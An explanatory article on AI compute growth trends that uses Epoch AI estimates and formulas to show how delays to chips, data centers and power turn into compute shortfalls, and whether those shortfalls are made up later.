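# One-time delays and slower growth in AI compute trends

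## Compute trends and the two ways they can fall behind

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), thousands of which work together in data centers. The amount has grown several-fold a year since about 2020, and many forecasts of AI progress assume it will keep growing at about that pace.

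Chips, buildings and power connections often arrive late. After a delay, compute may keep growing as fast as before, some months behind its old path, or the delay may be part of a lasting slowdown in growth. The two cases look similar at first but lead to very different amounts of compute a few years later. Telling them apart requires a few terms for describing growth and care about which quantity is growing.

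### Exponential growth on a logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number, called the growth factor, over every period of equal length. For compute, the period is usually a year. With a growth factor of 4, 100 units become 400 after one year, 1,600 after two and 6,400 after three.

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. A trend with a growth factor of 4 per year doubles every six months, since two doublings make a factor of four. Its gain after six months is 100%, which is less than half the yearly gain of 300% because the second doubling starts from a larger quantity. In general, a quantity that starts at C and has a yearly growth factor g reaches C × gᵗ after t years, and its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log g.

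The base-10 logarithm in that formula counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten: it is 1 for ten, 2 for a hundred, and 3 for a thousand. It can also be a fraction, and the logarithm of 4 is about 0.6. When two numbers multiply, their logarithms add, so fourfold annual growth adds about 0.6 orders of magnitude every year, whatever the starting point.

On a logarithmic chart, the vertical distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year rises the same distance each year, so it forms a straight line. A higher growth factor makes the line steeper.

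For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By this estimate, OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. On an ordinary chart, the second year's rise is almost five times as tall as the first. On a logarithmic chart, the rises are 0.57 and 0.65 orders of magnitude, so the trend is nearly a straight line, with capacity growing roughly fourfold a year.

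### Five things called compute

At least five different series are called "compute", and their growth factors currently range from 2.5 to 5. The claim that "compute is growing fourfold" therefore means little until the reader knows which series it refers to.

The broadest measure, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many AI chips the designers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei deliver each quarter. It converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast on that measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Performance in real use can differ from these specifications. Quarterly sales are a flow, the compute added in a period. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, this flow has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024,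 down from roughly 6 in 2023.

Adding up the flow gives the stock, which is the compute in place at a given moment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so fewer were running, about 16 million if the lag from sale to operation is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. The stock tripled during 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected about the same growth for that year. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

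The stock can triple while yearly sales grow only 2.5-fold because the surge of 2023 left the existing stock small compared with what arrives each year. This effect fades. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that arrived during the year. Sales 2.5 times as large would add 33 million in 2026, and the stock would grow by a factor of 2.7. After another year at the same rate of sales growth, the factor would fall below 2.6. For the stock to triple again in 2026, sales would have to triple too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which fits this calculation, though growth in sales alone would give nearly the same number.

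A laboratory's spending on compute is also a flow, measured in dollars. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power because the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. On that basis alone, a threefold rise in spending over a year would buy about 4.5 times as much compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and rental prices do not always reflect these gains. Epoch AI notes that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

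The size of the largest single data center is a record rather than a flow or a total, so it stays the same until a bigger site opens or an existing one expands. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, when xAI (now part of SpaceX) launched its Colossus 1 site in Memphis. The rate is uncertain because there have been so few record-holders. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the fitted growth factor mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1. The current record-holder, Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

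The same kind of record doubles every ten months when measured in electric power and every seven months when measured in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips account for nearly all of the difference. Doubling every ten months means growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 3.2 a year for computing capacity, close to the measured 3.3. Forecasters have to make this conversion before comparing a company's plans in gigawatts with a trend in computing capacity.

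The last series, the compute used in one training run, is the one that people who forecast AI capabilities cite most. It is measured in total arithmetic operations, so it depends on the number of chips, their speed, and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total rise of about four orders of magnitude. Evidence for the most recent part of this trend is thin because companies have disclosed little about their leading models since early 2025.

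The table sets out the current rates, all from Epoch AI.

| Series | Growth factor (per year) | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in one frontier training run | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Nov. 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | 6 months | 0.60 | Nov. 2026 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3 | 7 months | 0.52 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | Nov. 2026 |
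| Installed stock, worldwide | about 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 | May 2026 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | Nov. 2026 |
| *For comparison:* chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | Nov. 2026 |

Differences in annual growth factors that look modest in the table compound quickly. Over five years, a growth factor of 5 multiplies a quantity by about 3,100, while a factor of 2.5 multiplies it by about 98.

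Gaps of that size cannot persist, because the leading laboratories draw on the same chips as everyone else. Their compute has grown faster than the industry's partly because they have taken a larger share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's stock. A laboratory's compute growth could therefore slow in the late 2020s even if all chips and buildings are on schedule. A delay at one large site could hold back the data center record for months but have little effect on worldwide chip sales.

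### The fourfold example

Delays are easiest to calculate with a growth factor of 4 a year, because compute then doubles exactly every six months. The figure comes from Epoch AI's earlier work on frontier training compute, which estimated growth at four to five times a year, a range Epoch AI still cited in May 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate for the same series is now 5, with a 90% confidence interval from 4 to 6, so 4 is at the bottom of the current range.

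The rate is still a reasonable example. Anthropic's spending is growing that fast, and so did OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 and 2025. It also lies between the fivefold rate for training runs and the slower rates for chips and data centers. The difference between a delay and a slowdown doesn't depend on the exact number, although a delay of a given length reduces compute more when the trend is faster.

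### A parallel line and a flatter line

Fourfold growth appears as a straight, rising line on a logarithmic chart. If a shortage of some component stops growth for a few months and growth then resumes at the old rate, the new line runs parallel to the old one, a little lower. This is a level shift, a lasting change in the height of a trend with no change in its growth rate.

The horizontal gap between the parallel lines is the length of the delay, and the vertical gap is the proportion of compute missing on a given date. Both stay the same as long as the lines stay parallel. On a chart with a linear scale, the two paths would seem to spread apart, because a fixed proportion of a growing total is a growing amount. A forecaster using that chart could easily mistake a single delay for a trend in steady decline.

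The other case is a growth slowdown, a lasting fall in the growth rate. Suppose the annual growth factor falls from 4 to 3 and stays there. Compute then gains 0.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.60, so the trend line becomes less steep. Every year, a larger proportion of the expected compute is missing, and each milestone is delayed by more than the one before. Growth can slow without a halt or any other single event, for instance if every new generation of data centers takes somewhat longer to build than the last.

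Both definitions cover only lasting changes. A trend can also fall behind temporarily, then grow faster than usual until it rejoins its old line. This might happen when finished chips have been waiting for a late building and all start running at once. Real trends can also combine the patterns, with a sudden drop followed by slower growth.

In the first months after a delay, all of these paths can pass through the same few data points below the old trend line. Only later data can distinguish them, and this takes longer when the data are noisy. The growth factor for the largest data center has a range of 2.3 to 5.1, so it could be well below or well above 4 even before any delay appears in the data.

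## How a six-month slip becomes a compute shortfall

The share of compute that a delay removes depends on two numbers, the length of the delay and the growth factor.

### From a slip to a shortfall

A slip is the time between the planned and the actual date of a delivery. Suppose a company plans to multiply its compute by g every year, and everything arrives d years late. On any date, the company has the compute it had planned to have d years earlier. The plan grows by a factor of gᵈ in that time, so the company has 1/gᵈ of the planned amount, also written g⁻ᵈ. The shortfall, the percentage of planned compute that is missing, is therefore:

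shortfall = 1 − g⁻ᵈ

For example, a company that expects its compute to grow fourfold a year might plan to have 100 units in January, 200 in July and 400 the following January. If everything is six months late, it will have only 200 units that second January, 50% less than planned. The shortfall would be 29% for a three-month slip and 75% for a twelve-month slip.

The loss is large because most of the compute on a fast trend is new. Half of the compute this company plans to have on any date is due to arrive in the preceding six months. If deliveries slip by six months, the company will have none of that half on the planned date, even if every older chip works normally.

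| Slip | Growth factor 2.5 | Growth factor 3 | Growth factor 4 | Growth factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| 6 months | 37% | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| 9 months | 50% | 56% | 65% | 70% |
| 12 months | 60% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

If compute grows fourfold a year, from 100 units to 400, it reaches 200 units after six months. A company that slips by six months therefore ends the year with 200 units instead of 400, a shortfall of 50%. Halving the year's 300% growth to 150% would wrongly give 250 units and a shortfall of 37.5%. The shortfall also isn't proportional to the length of the delay. A three-month delay causes more than half the shortfall of a six-month delay, and a twelve-month delay causes a shortfall of 75%, not 100%.

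Using the wrong column can cause an error just as large. If all chip deliveries slipped by six months, applying the fivefold annual growth rate for training runs would give a shortfall of 55%. But quarterly chip deliveries grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, so they would be only 37% below plan. Uncertainty about the training rate matters less, because the shortfall from a six-month slip ranges only from 50% to 59% across Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6.

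### From a shortfall to an equivalent delay

Sometimes a forecaster knows how much compute is missing but not how late anything is, for instance after a company cancels a site. The formula also works in reverse. If s is the shortfall as a fraction, the equivalent delay in years is:

d = −log(1 − s) ÷ log g

This is the time by which the whole trend would have to be late to produce that shortfall.

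| Shortfall | Growth factor 2.5 | Growth factor 3 | Growth factor 4 | Growth factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 75% | 18.2 months | 15.1 months | 12.0 months | 10.3 months |

When compute grows fast, a large loss can amount to a short delay. At fivefold annual growth, a company that loses a quarter of its planned compute is about two months behind.

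Equivalent delays are also easier to combine than percentages. Suppose a three-month slip in chip production is followed by a three-month slip in construction, and the two add up to six months. At fourfold annual growth, each slip leaves 71% of the compute there would otherwise be, so together they leave 71% of 71%, or 50%. Adding the two 29% shortfalls would give nearly 60% instead of the correct 50%.

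### When only part of the capacity is late

Usually some projects are late and others are on time. If a fraction f of every delivery is late by d, the rest of the planned compute is there in full and the late part has shrunk to g⁻ᵈ of its planned size. The shortfall is then:

shortfall = f × (1 − g⁻ᵈ)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay to all capacity causes a 29.3% shortfall. If only 40% of capacity is late, the shortfall is 0.4 × 29.3%, or 11.7%, which is equivalent to delaying all capacity by about 1.1 months. At threefold annual growth, close to the current rate for the world's installed stock, the shortfall would be 9.6%.

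These numbers resemble an estimate for 2026 by SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax's data point to possible delays at 40% of sites, with major projects missing their deadlines by more than three months. The companies deny it. Even if the estimate is right, the formula needs the share of capacity that is delayed, and 40% of sites could hold much more or much less than 40% of the capacity.

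In this example, averaging the delays gives 1.2 months (40% of three months), close to the equivalent delay of 1.1 months. The gap widens when some delays are very long, because each extra month of delay removes less compute than the month before. At fourfold annual growth, the first six months of a slip remove 50% of the planned compute and the next six remove another 25%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and companies install the rest almost immediately. If the total number of chips quadruples each year, the running chips are one-third of the total plus a quarter of the other two-thirds, or half. Delaying every chip by six months would have the same effect, although the average wait is eight months and most chips wait twelve. A forecaster who assumed every chip waited a year would conclude that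 only 25% were running.

If a slip affects 40% of every delivery, the shortfall cannot exceed 40%, even if that part never arrives. At fourfold annual growth, a 40% shortfall is equivalent to delaying all deliveries by 4.4 months.

### When only one ingredient is late

We have assumed so far that a late delivery contains exactly what the company originally planned to install. But compute grows partly because chips improve, so a building finished late can hold better chips than planned.

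Part of the fourfold yearly growth comes from chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates improves by a factor of 1.49 a year. The rest, mainly higher spending on chips and data centers, must then grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7. If data centers are six months late but chip development stays on schedule, the delay affects only the factor of 2.7. The shortfall is then 1 − 2.7⁻⁰·⁵, or about 39% instead of 50%, which is equivalent to delaying all of the growth by 4.3 months.

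The same method works for late chips. If a new generation slips by six months and companies still fill their buildings on time with the previous generation, only the factor of 1.49 is delayed. The shortfall is 18%, equivalent to a delay of 1.7 months. The two equivalent delays add up to six months.

Growth in computing power from real deliveries can also be split into growth in the number of chips and growth in the power of each chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because a larger share were of a more powerful type. The increase in number alone would have raised the total from 1 million to about 1.65 million, and the better mix alone would have raised it to about 1.2 million.

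The 39% shortfall from late buildings depends on when the delay happens, since chips improve in spurts. A late building gets much better chips only if a new generation arrives while it is unfinished. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. With total growth held at fourfold a year, a six-month building delay would cause a 48% shortfall at the slower rate of chip improvement and a 29% shortfall at the faster one.

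For a building with a fixed power supply, performance per watt is a better measure than performance per dollar. OpenAI's data center power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity quadrupled, so Epoch AI's estimates imply that capacity per watt improved by about a third each year. If the power had arrived six months late and OpenAI had used it for current chips, the shortfall would have been 42%. These results are approximate because OpenAI rounded its power figures for 2023 and 2024 to 0.2 and 0.6 gigawatts.

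All of this assumes that companies wait to buy chips until a building is nearly ready. According to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg column, Amazon, Microsoft and other large cloud companies usually order servers only months before a site opens and avoid stockpiling chips that could become outdated before they have power. But TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports an allegation that Amazon receives billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month even though some sites are not ready and have no electricity. If a company stores chips and installs them when the building opens, it gets no benefit from newer ones, and the shortfall is the full 50%.

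At first, the 39% shortfall applies only to newly opened capacity. The installed stock also includes chips from before the delay, which are no better than planned. If a company's buildings all begin to slip by six months, its stock is 50% below plan when the first late building opens and 44% below after another six months. The shortfall approaches 39% as late buildings make up most of the total. Any further recovery depends on how fast the company can build afterward.

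### Stocks, flows and training runs

A delay cuts the flow of new compute immediately, while the stock of compute falls behind plan gradually. Suppose deliveries growing fourfold a year stop for six months and then resume, with each one six months late. During the stoppage, the flow is 100% below plan. The stock stays the same size, which puts it 11% below plan after one month, 29% after three and 50% after six. When deliveries resume, both are 50% below plan.

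The drop in deliveries during one bad quarter therefore overstates the loss of usable compute, while the stock shortfall soon after a delay begins understates it. A yearly total can also mislead. If the pause began on January 1, the company would have 44% fewer chip-hours that year than planned, but its stock at the end of the year would be 50% below plan.

At their current growth rates, a permanent six-month slip puts quarterly chip sales 37% below plan and the installed stock about 42% below.

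A training run uses compute over weeks or months, so the effect of a delay depends on how the developer responds. If the developer waits for the late cluster and then trains as planned, the model gets all of its intended compute but comes out late. If every developer did this and finished six months late, frontier training compute on a given date would be 55% below its trend of fivefold growth per year.

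A developer with a fixed deadline and no other chips loses compute in proportion to the time lost, regardless of the growth factor. If a cluster for a three-month run opens one month late, the run lasts only two months and uses a third less compute.

A developer could also start on time with fewer chips and train for longer. Longer runs account for some of the past growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI. At fourfold annual growth, a three-month slip leaves a developer with 29% fewer chips than planned, but it could still reach the planned total compute by extending a 90-day run to 127 days. The model would be about five weeks late, and the chips would be unavailable for other work during that time.

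Some runs use a fleet that grows while they are under way. If a six-month run uses a constant share of a fleet meant to grow fourfold a year, and deliveries stop halfway through the run, the fleet ends up 29% smaller than planned, but the run loses only about 10% of its compute. The run loses less because the fleet grew as planned for the first three months and fell behind gradually over the next three.

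### Chips sold but not yet running

Every AI chip spends time in transit, in storage or being installed before anyone can use it. Companies plan for this lag, so it isn't a slip, but it affects the calculation in the same way. The compute running today is roughly what chip designers had sold by some earlier date.

Epoch AI's estimates of running compute at the end of 2025 can be used to check the formula. The stock of chips sold tripled over the year to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 3 is the right growth factor. The table also shows the results with the faster rates.

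| Lag | Epoch AI's estimate | Formula, growth factor 3 | Formula, growth factor 4 | Formula, growth factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16 million | 15.2 million | 14.1 million | 13.4 million |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 11.5 million | 10.0 million | 8.9 million |

With the right growth factor, the formula is within about 5% of both estimates. Its results are slightly low because sales did not follow a smooth curve. The stock rose from 16 to 20 million in the last quarter, or about 2.4-fold a year, after growing faster in the quarter before. Rounding may account for some of the difference. With the fivefold training rate, the formula's result differs from the two-quarter estimate by about 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice OpenAI's total computing capacity at the time.

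On the same figures, if installation had taken two quarters instead of the usual one, 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running instead of 16 million, a shortfall of 25%. The formula gives a similar shortfall, 24%.

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one. It used this range to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's compute was running at the end of 2025. Its central estimates are 69% of about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google and 74% of 2.3 million for Meta. Google's share is lower because its fleet grew faster that year, about 3.7-fold compared with 2.8-fold for Meta. The formula with a lag of one quarter gives slightly higher shares, 72% and 77%. Uncertainty about the lag has a much larger effect, since Google's share could be anywhere from 55% to 88%.

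Direct evidence on the lag is scarce. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". For a fleet that triples every year, a cut from thirteen weeks to four would add about 21% to running compute without any more chips. CoreWeave's figures leave out the time before delivery. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, so it may record the revenue before a cloud company receives anything.

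The lag can also change for the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received the servers. Sales figures for that period therefore overstate running compute by more than usual. Epoch AI argues that such problems would soon show up in sales, because customers who cannot install chips will eventually stop buying them. Continued strong sales would therefore suggest that earlier installations went reasonably well. The argument is weaker in the short term, since customers may buy early to secure a place in the queue.

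Amazon may be doing this now, if the allegation that TechSpot relays is correct. AI companies also reportedly hold nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in use. That total does not show that the lag has grown, because when a fleet triples every year, the value of equipment not yet in use rises quickly even if each chip takes no longer to enter service than before. A longer lag would raise the amount of equipment not yet in use relative to the amount already running.

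## When a shortfall is made up and when it lasts

A company that plans to grow its compute fourfold a year but receives no new compute for six months will have half of what it planned at the end of that period. Whether it is still 50% short a year or two later depends on the deliveries that follow.

### One interruption, three outcomes

Suppose the company has 100 units of compute in January and plans to have 200 in July, 800 the following July and 3,200 the July after that. No new compute arrives in the first six months, so it still has 100 units in the first July.

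If the missing units were already built and stored in a warehouse until a building got power, all 100 can start running in July. Later deliveries keep their original dates, and the company is back on plan at once.

Or a factory shutdown may mean that nobody ever made the missing units. If the factory reopens in July and produces only what the original plan required from then on, the company stays 100 units short permanently. But 100 units is 50% of a planned total of 200, 12.5% of 800 and about 3% of 3,200, so the percentage shortfall shrinks as the total grows, even though nobody replaces the lost output.

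If every later delivery is also delayed by six months, the shortfall stays at 50%, and only this case is a level shift. The company then has 400 units instead of 800, and later 1,600 instead of 3,200.

| What happens after the interruption | Shortfall 0.5 years after it began | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late batch arrives and later deliveries keep their dates | 50%, then 0% | 0% | 0% |
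| Six months of output is lost, then production resumes at the planned rate | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| The whole schedule moves by six months | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If output is lost but production then returns to its planned level, the equivalent delay shrinks from six months to about five weeks after one year and to eight days after two years.

To recover in that way after a six-month shutdown, the factory has to restart at twice the output it had when it stopped, because planned monthly output doubles every six months on a trend of fourfold growth a year. It can do this only if the company kept adding production lines during the shutdown. If the factory restarts at its old output and grows at the old rate, it will reach every later output level six months behind schedule.

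Growth rates after an interruption can be misleading. In the year after the first July, compute grows eightfold if the late batch arrives, sevenfold if production returns to plan and fourfold if the schedule has moved. Sevenfold growth means only that deliveries are back to what the company planned, but a forecaster could easily mistake it for an acceleration. The company is still 50% short after fourfold growth, even though that rate looks like a return to normal.

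When compute grows more slowly, losing a batch of output causes a smaller shortfall at first, but the shortfall takes longer to shrink. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing six months of output causes a shortfall of 37%, which falls to 15% a year later and 6% the year after.

Even a full recovery doesn't restore the computing time lost in the meantime. Over the first calendar year, the company gets 10% fewer chip-hours than planned if the late batch arrives in July, 33% fewer if the output is lost and 44% fewer if the schedule moves later.

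### The cost of catching up

Once the schedule has moved, the company can rejoin its old trend only by growing faster than the trend for a while. If the shortfall is s, the trend's growth factor is g and the company wants to catch up in n years, it needs a yearly growth factor of:

g × (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1/n)

A company with half its planned compute needs eightfold growth to return to the trend in one year, because its compute has to quadruple to match the trend's growth and double again to close the gap. Catching up over two years takes about 5.7-fold growth each year.

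| Shortfall on a fourfold trend | Yearly growth factor to catch up in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 |

How hard it is to catch up depends on what suppliers have prepared for. To go from 100 units to 800 in a year, the company needs 700 new ones. The original plan called for 600 that year, so suppliers who kept expanding for it would have to deliver only 17% more. The delayed schedule calls for 300, so suppliers who slowed down to match it would have to deliver 2.3 times as much as they had prepared for.

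Worldwide chip sales are currently growing 2.5-fold a year. If they fell six months behind that trend, they would have to grow almost fourfold to catch up within a year. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, but that is only a rough precedent because they started from a much smaller base.

### What allows a recovery and what prevents one

Companies recover most easily from a delay when their projects don't depend on one another. Microsoft is constructing nine buildings at once at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* assumes they will take two years from May 2026, when crews were preparing the ground, and raise the site's capacity from about 0.9 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A cooling problem in one building would delay about a ninth of that increase, while a shortage of chips or power could delay all of it.

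Recovery is harder when each step has to wait for the one before. Meta is also building nine data halls at its Hyperion site in Louisiana. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of them complete and several others close behind. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that none will operate until the end of 2028, by which time the local utility expects to have two gas-fired power plants running next to the site. The rest of the planned compute depends on another plant, due in 2029. Because the compute depends on the power plants, finishing the buildings sooner would not bring any of it forward, and falling a few months behind on the last halls might not delay it.

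Starting an extra site is a slow way to make up a shortfall. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a trend that grows fourfold a year rises sixteenfold in that time. In the example, the company is 100 units short in the first July. If its whole schedule has moved later, it will be 1,600 units short two years after that, so a site begun that July would have to supply 16 times the original shortfall to close the gap. Most of the recovery in the first two years has to come from projects already under way.

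Expanding an existing site can be much faster. Colossus 2 in Memphis grew from about 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1.1 million in June 2026, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its owner, xAI, got power quickly by installing gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi.

Chip factories can make up lost output if they have spare capacity. A factory that normally runs at 80% of capacity could replace a lost month of output in four months by running at full capacity. A factory that already runs at full capacity can return to its planned rate but cannot replace the lost output. A company can keep its place in the queue for later equipment by keeping its orders during a delay. If it cancels them, all its later sites may be delayed too.

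When suppliers are at full output, one company can still catch up by outbidding others for chips. Its compute returns to trend, but the other companies fall further behind and the world's total doesn't change. A recovery at one company is therefore weak evidence that the industry has recovered.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

Economists ask a similar question about recessions: does output return to its old trend, or does it grow from a lower level? They treat an interruption as a shock, an unexpected change in a series, and measure how much of it remains later. Let the gap be the distance between the logarithm of compute and a fixed trend line. In a simple model:

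gap this year = ρ × gap last year + new shock

If ρ is between 0 and 1, each shock fades and the series returns to its trend. If ρ is 1, each shock lasts forever, and the series is a random walk with drift. The drift is the usual yearly growth, which is added to the series' current level.

Halving compute creates a gap of 0.30 orders of magnitude. If the whole schedule has shifted later, the gap stays at 0.30, as it would with ρ equal to 1. If output was lost but production then returned to plan, the gap shrinks to 0.06 after one year and 0.01 after two, roughly as it would with ρ equal to 0.2.

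The two models give different forecasts from the same data. For the company with 100 units in July instead of 200, a forecaster who expects a return to trend predicts 800 units a year later, while one who uses a random walk starts from the latest figure and predicts 400. Both assume that the underlying growth rate is still fourfold a year. Schedules that keep stretching are a separate problem because they lower the growth rate itself.

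The models also differ in how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose independent shocks typically move compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or about 25%. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so the typical forecast error after four years is 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. If shocks mostly fade within a year, the typical error stays near 0.1 orders of magnitude.

In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982), Nelson and Plosser tested whether 14 annual series for the United States, including output, employment, prices and wages, return to trend after a shock. The series began between 1860 and 1909 and ended in 1970. Nelson and Plosser could rule out a ρ of 1 only for the unemployment rate. The other 13 series were consistent with shocks that never fade.

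That does not prove that shocks are permanent, because the test has trouble distinguishing a slow recovery from no recovery. For real national output, Nelson and Plosser estimated ρ at about 0.83. Taken at face value, this suggests that output makes up about a sixth of the remaining shortfall each year. But even with 62 years of data, they could not rule out a ρ of 1, which would mean the shortfall is permanent.

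In *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), Cerra and Saxena used data from 190 countries between 1960 and 2001 to estimate how financial and political crises affected later growth and the cumulative effect on output. The lasting losses in output ranged from about 4% to 16%, depending on the type of crisis. Ten years after a financial crisis, countries had regained less than one percentage point of the loss. Growth had returned to normal but had not risen above it for long enough to close the gap. Countries recovered more after civil wars, making up roughly half of an initial fall in output of about 6%.

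These results are a reason not to assume that compute will return to its old trend, but they provide little evidence about how likely a return is. Compute grows so fast that it can outgrow a one-time loss. A fixed loss of capacity shrinks by about 3% a year relative to an economy growing 3% a year, but by 75% a year relative to compute growing fourfold a year. That advantage disappears if the interruption also stops suppliers from expanding.

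### The record for the largest data center

Data series on AI compute are too short for the test that Nelson and Plosser used. In June 2026, Epoch AI had only ten data points when it fitted a trend line to the largest data center's computing capacity, which has doubled about every seven months. But the data centers that could next become the largest are already under construction, so their expected size and opening dates can be compared with the trend line.

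In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 25% above the trend line, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. That record would stand for fifteen months, when none since August 2024 had lasted six. By the end of September 2027, it would be 72% below the trend line, more than a year behind.

Epoch AI then expected the record to return to trend when two much larger sites opened, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta Hyperion. With Hyperion, the record would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The fitted line gives 5.2 million for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from 3.6 to 7.6 million. The record would have been just inside that interval, but 29% below the line and about three and a half months behind it.

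A recovery that fast was plausible because the new sites didn't depend on Colossus 2. A record is also less sensitive to delays than most series, since only the largest site counts. As of June, the next expansion of Amazon's New Carlisle site, to 0.82 million H100-equivalents, was due later that month, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* dates it to October. This delay didn't affect the record because Colossus 2 was already larger.

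Since June, the outlook has improved for the start of the expected plateau but worsened for its end. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.48 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the trend line. Epoch AI's projection for February 2027, 1.82 million, is about 4% below the line. Expanding this one site has removed several months of the expected plateau.

The return to trend now looks much less likely. At the end of October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents but kept the opening date at November 2027. It now assumes that B300s, an older Nvidia chip, will fill part of the site and that there will be fewer of the newer Rubin chips. A site can therefore open on time with far less compute than expected.

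Hyperion was delayed. Epoch AI now expects no compute there until the end of 2028, when it projects 2.8 million H100-equivalents, rising to 5.2 million a year later. Cedar Rapids would therefore hold the record in January 2028, with 2.25 million H100-equivalents. That would be 57% below the trend line and more than eight months behind it, compared with three and a half months in the June projection.

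The table compares the line with the latest estimate for each site that could set a record. The projection for Goodnight, a Google site, dates from June. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, from July. The line's value for 2028 assumes the same growth factor of 3.3.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | June trend line (million) | Shortfall | Equivalent delay |
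|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 | 1.4 | none | none |
| Feb. 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 | 1.9 | 4% | under 1 month |
| Oct. 2027 | Goodnight | 2.0 | 3.9 | 49% | 7 months |
| Nov. 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 | 4.5 | 50% | 7 months |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 | 8.1 | 44% | 6 months |
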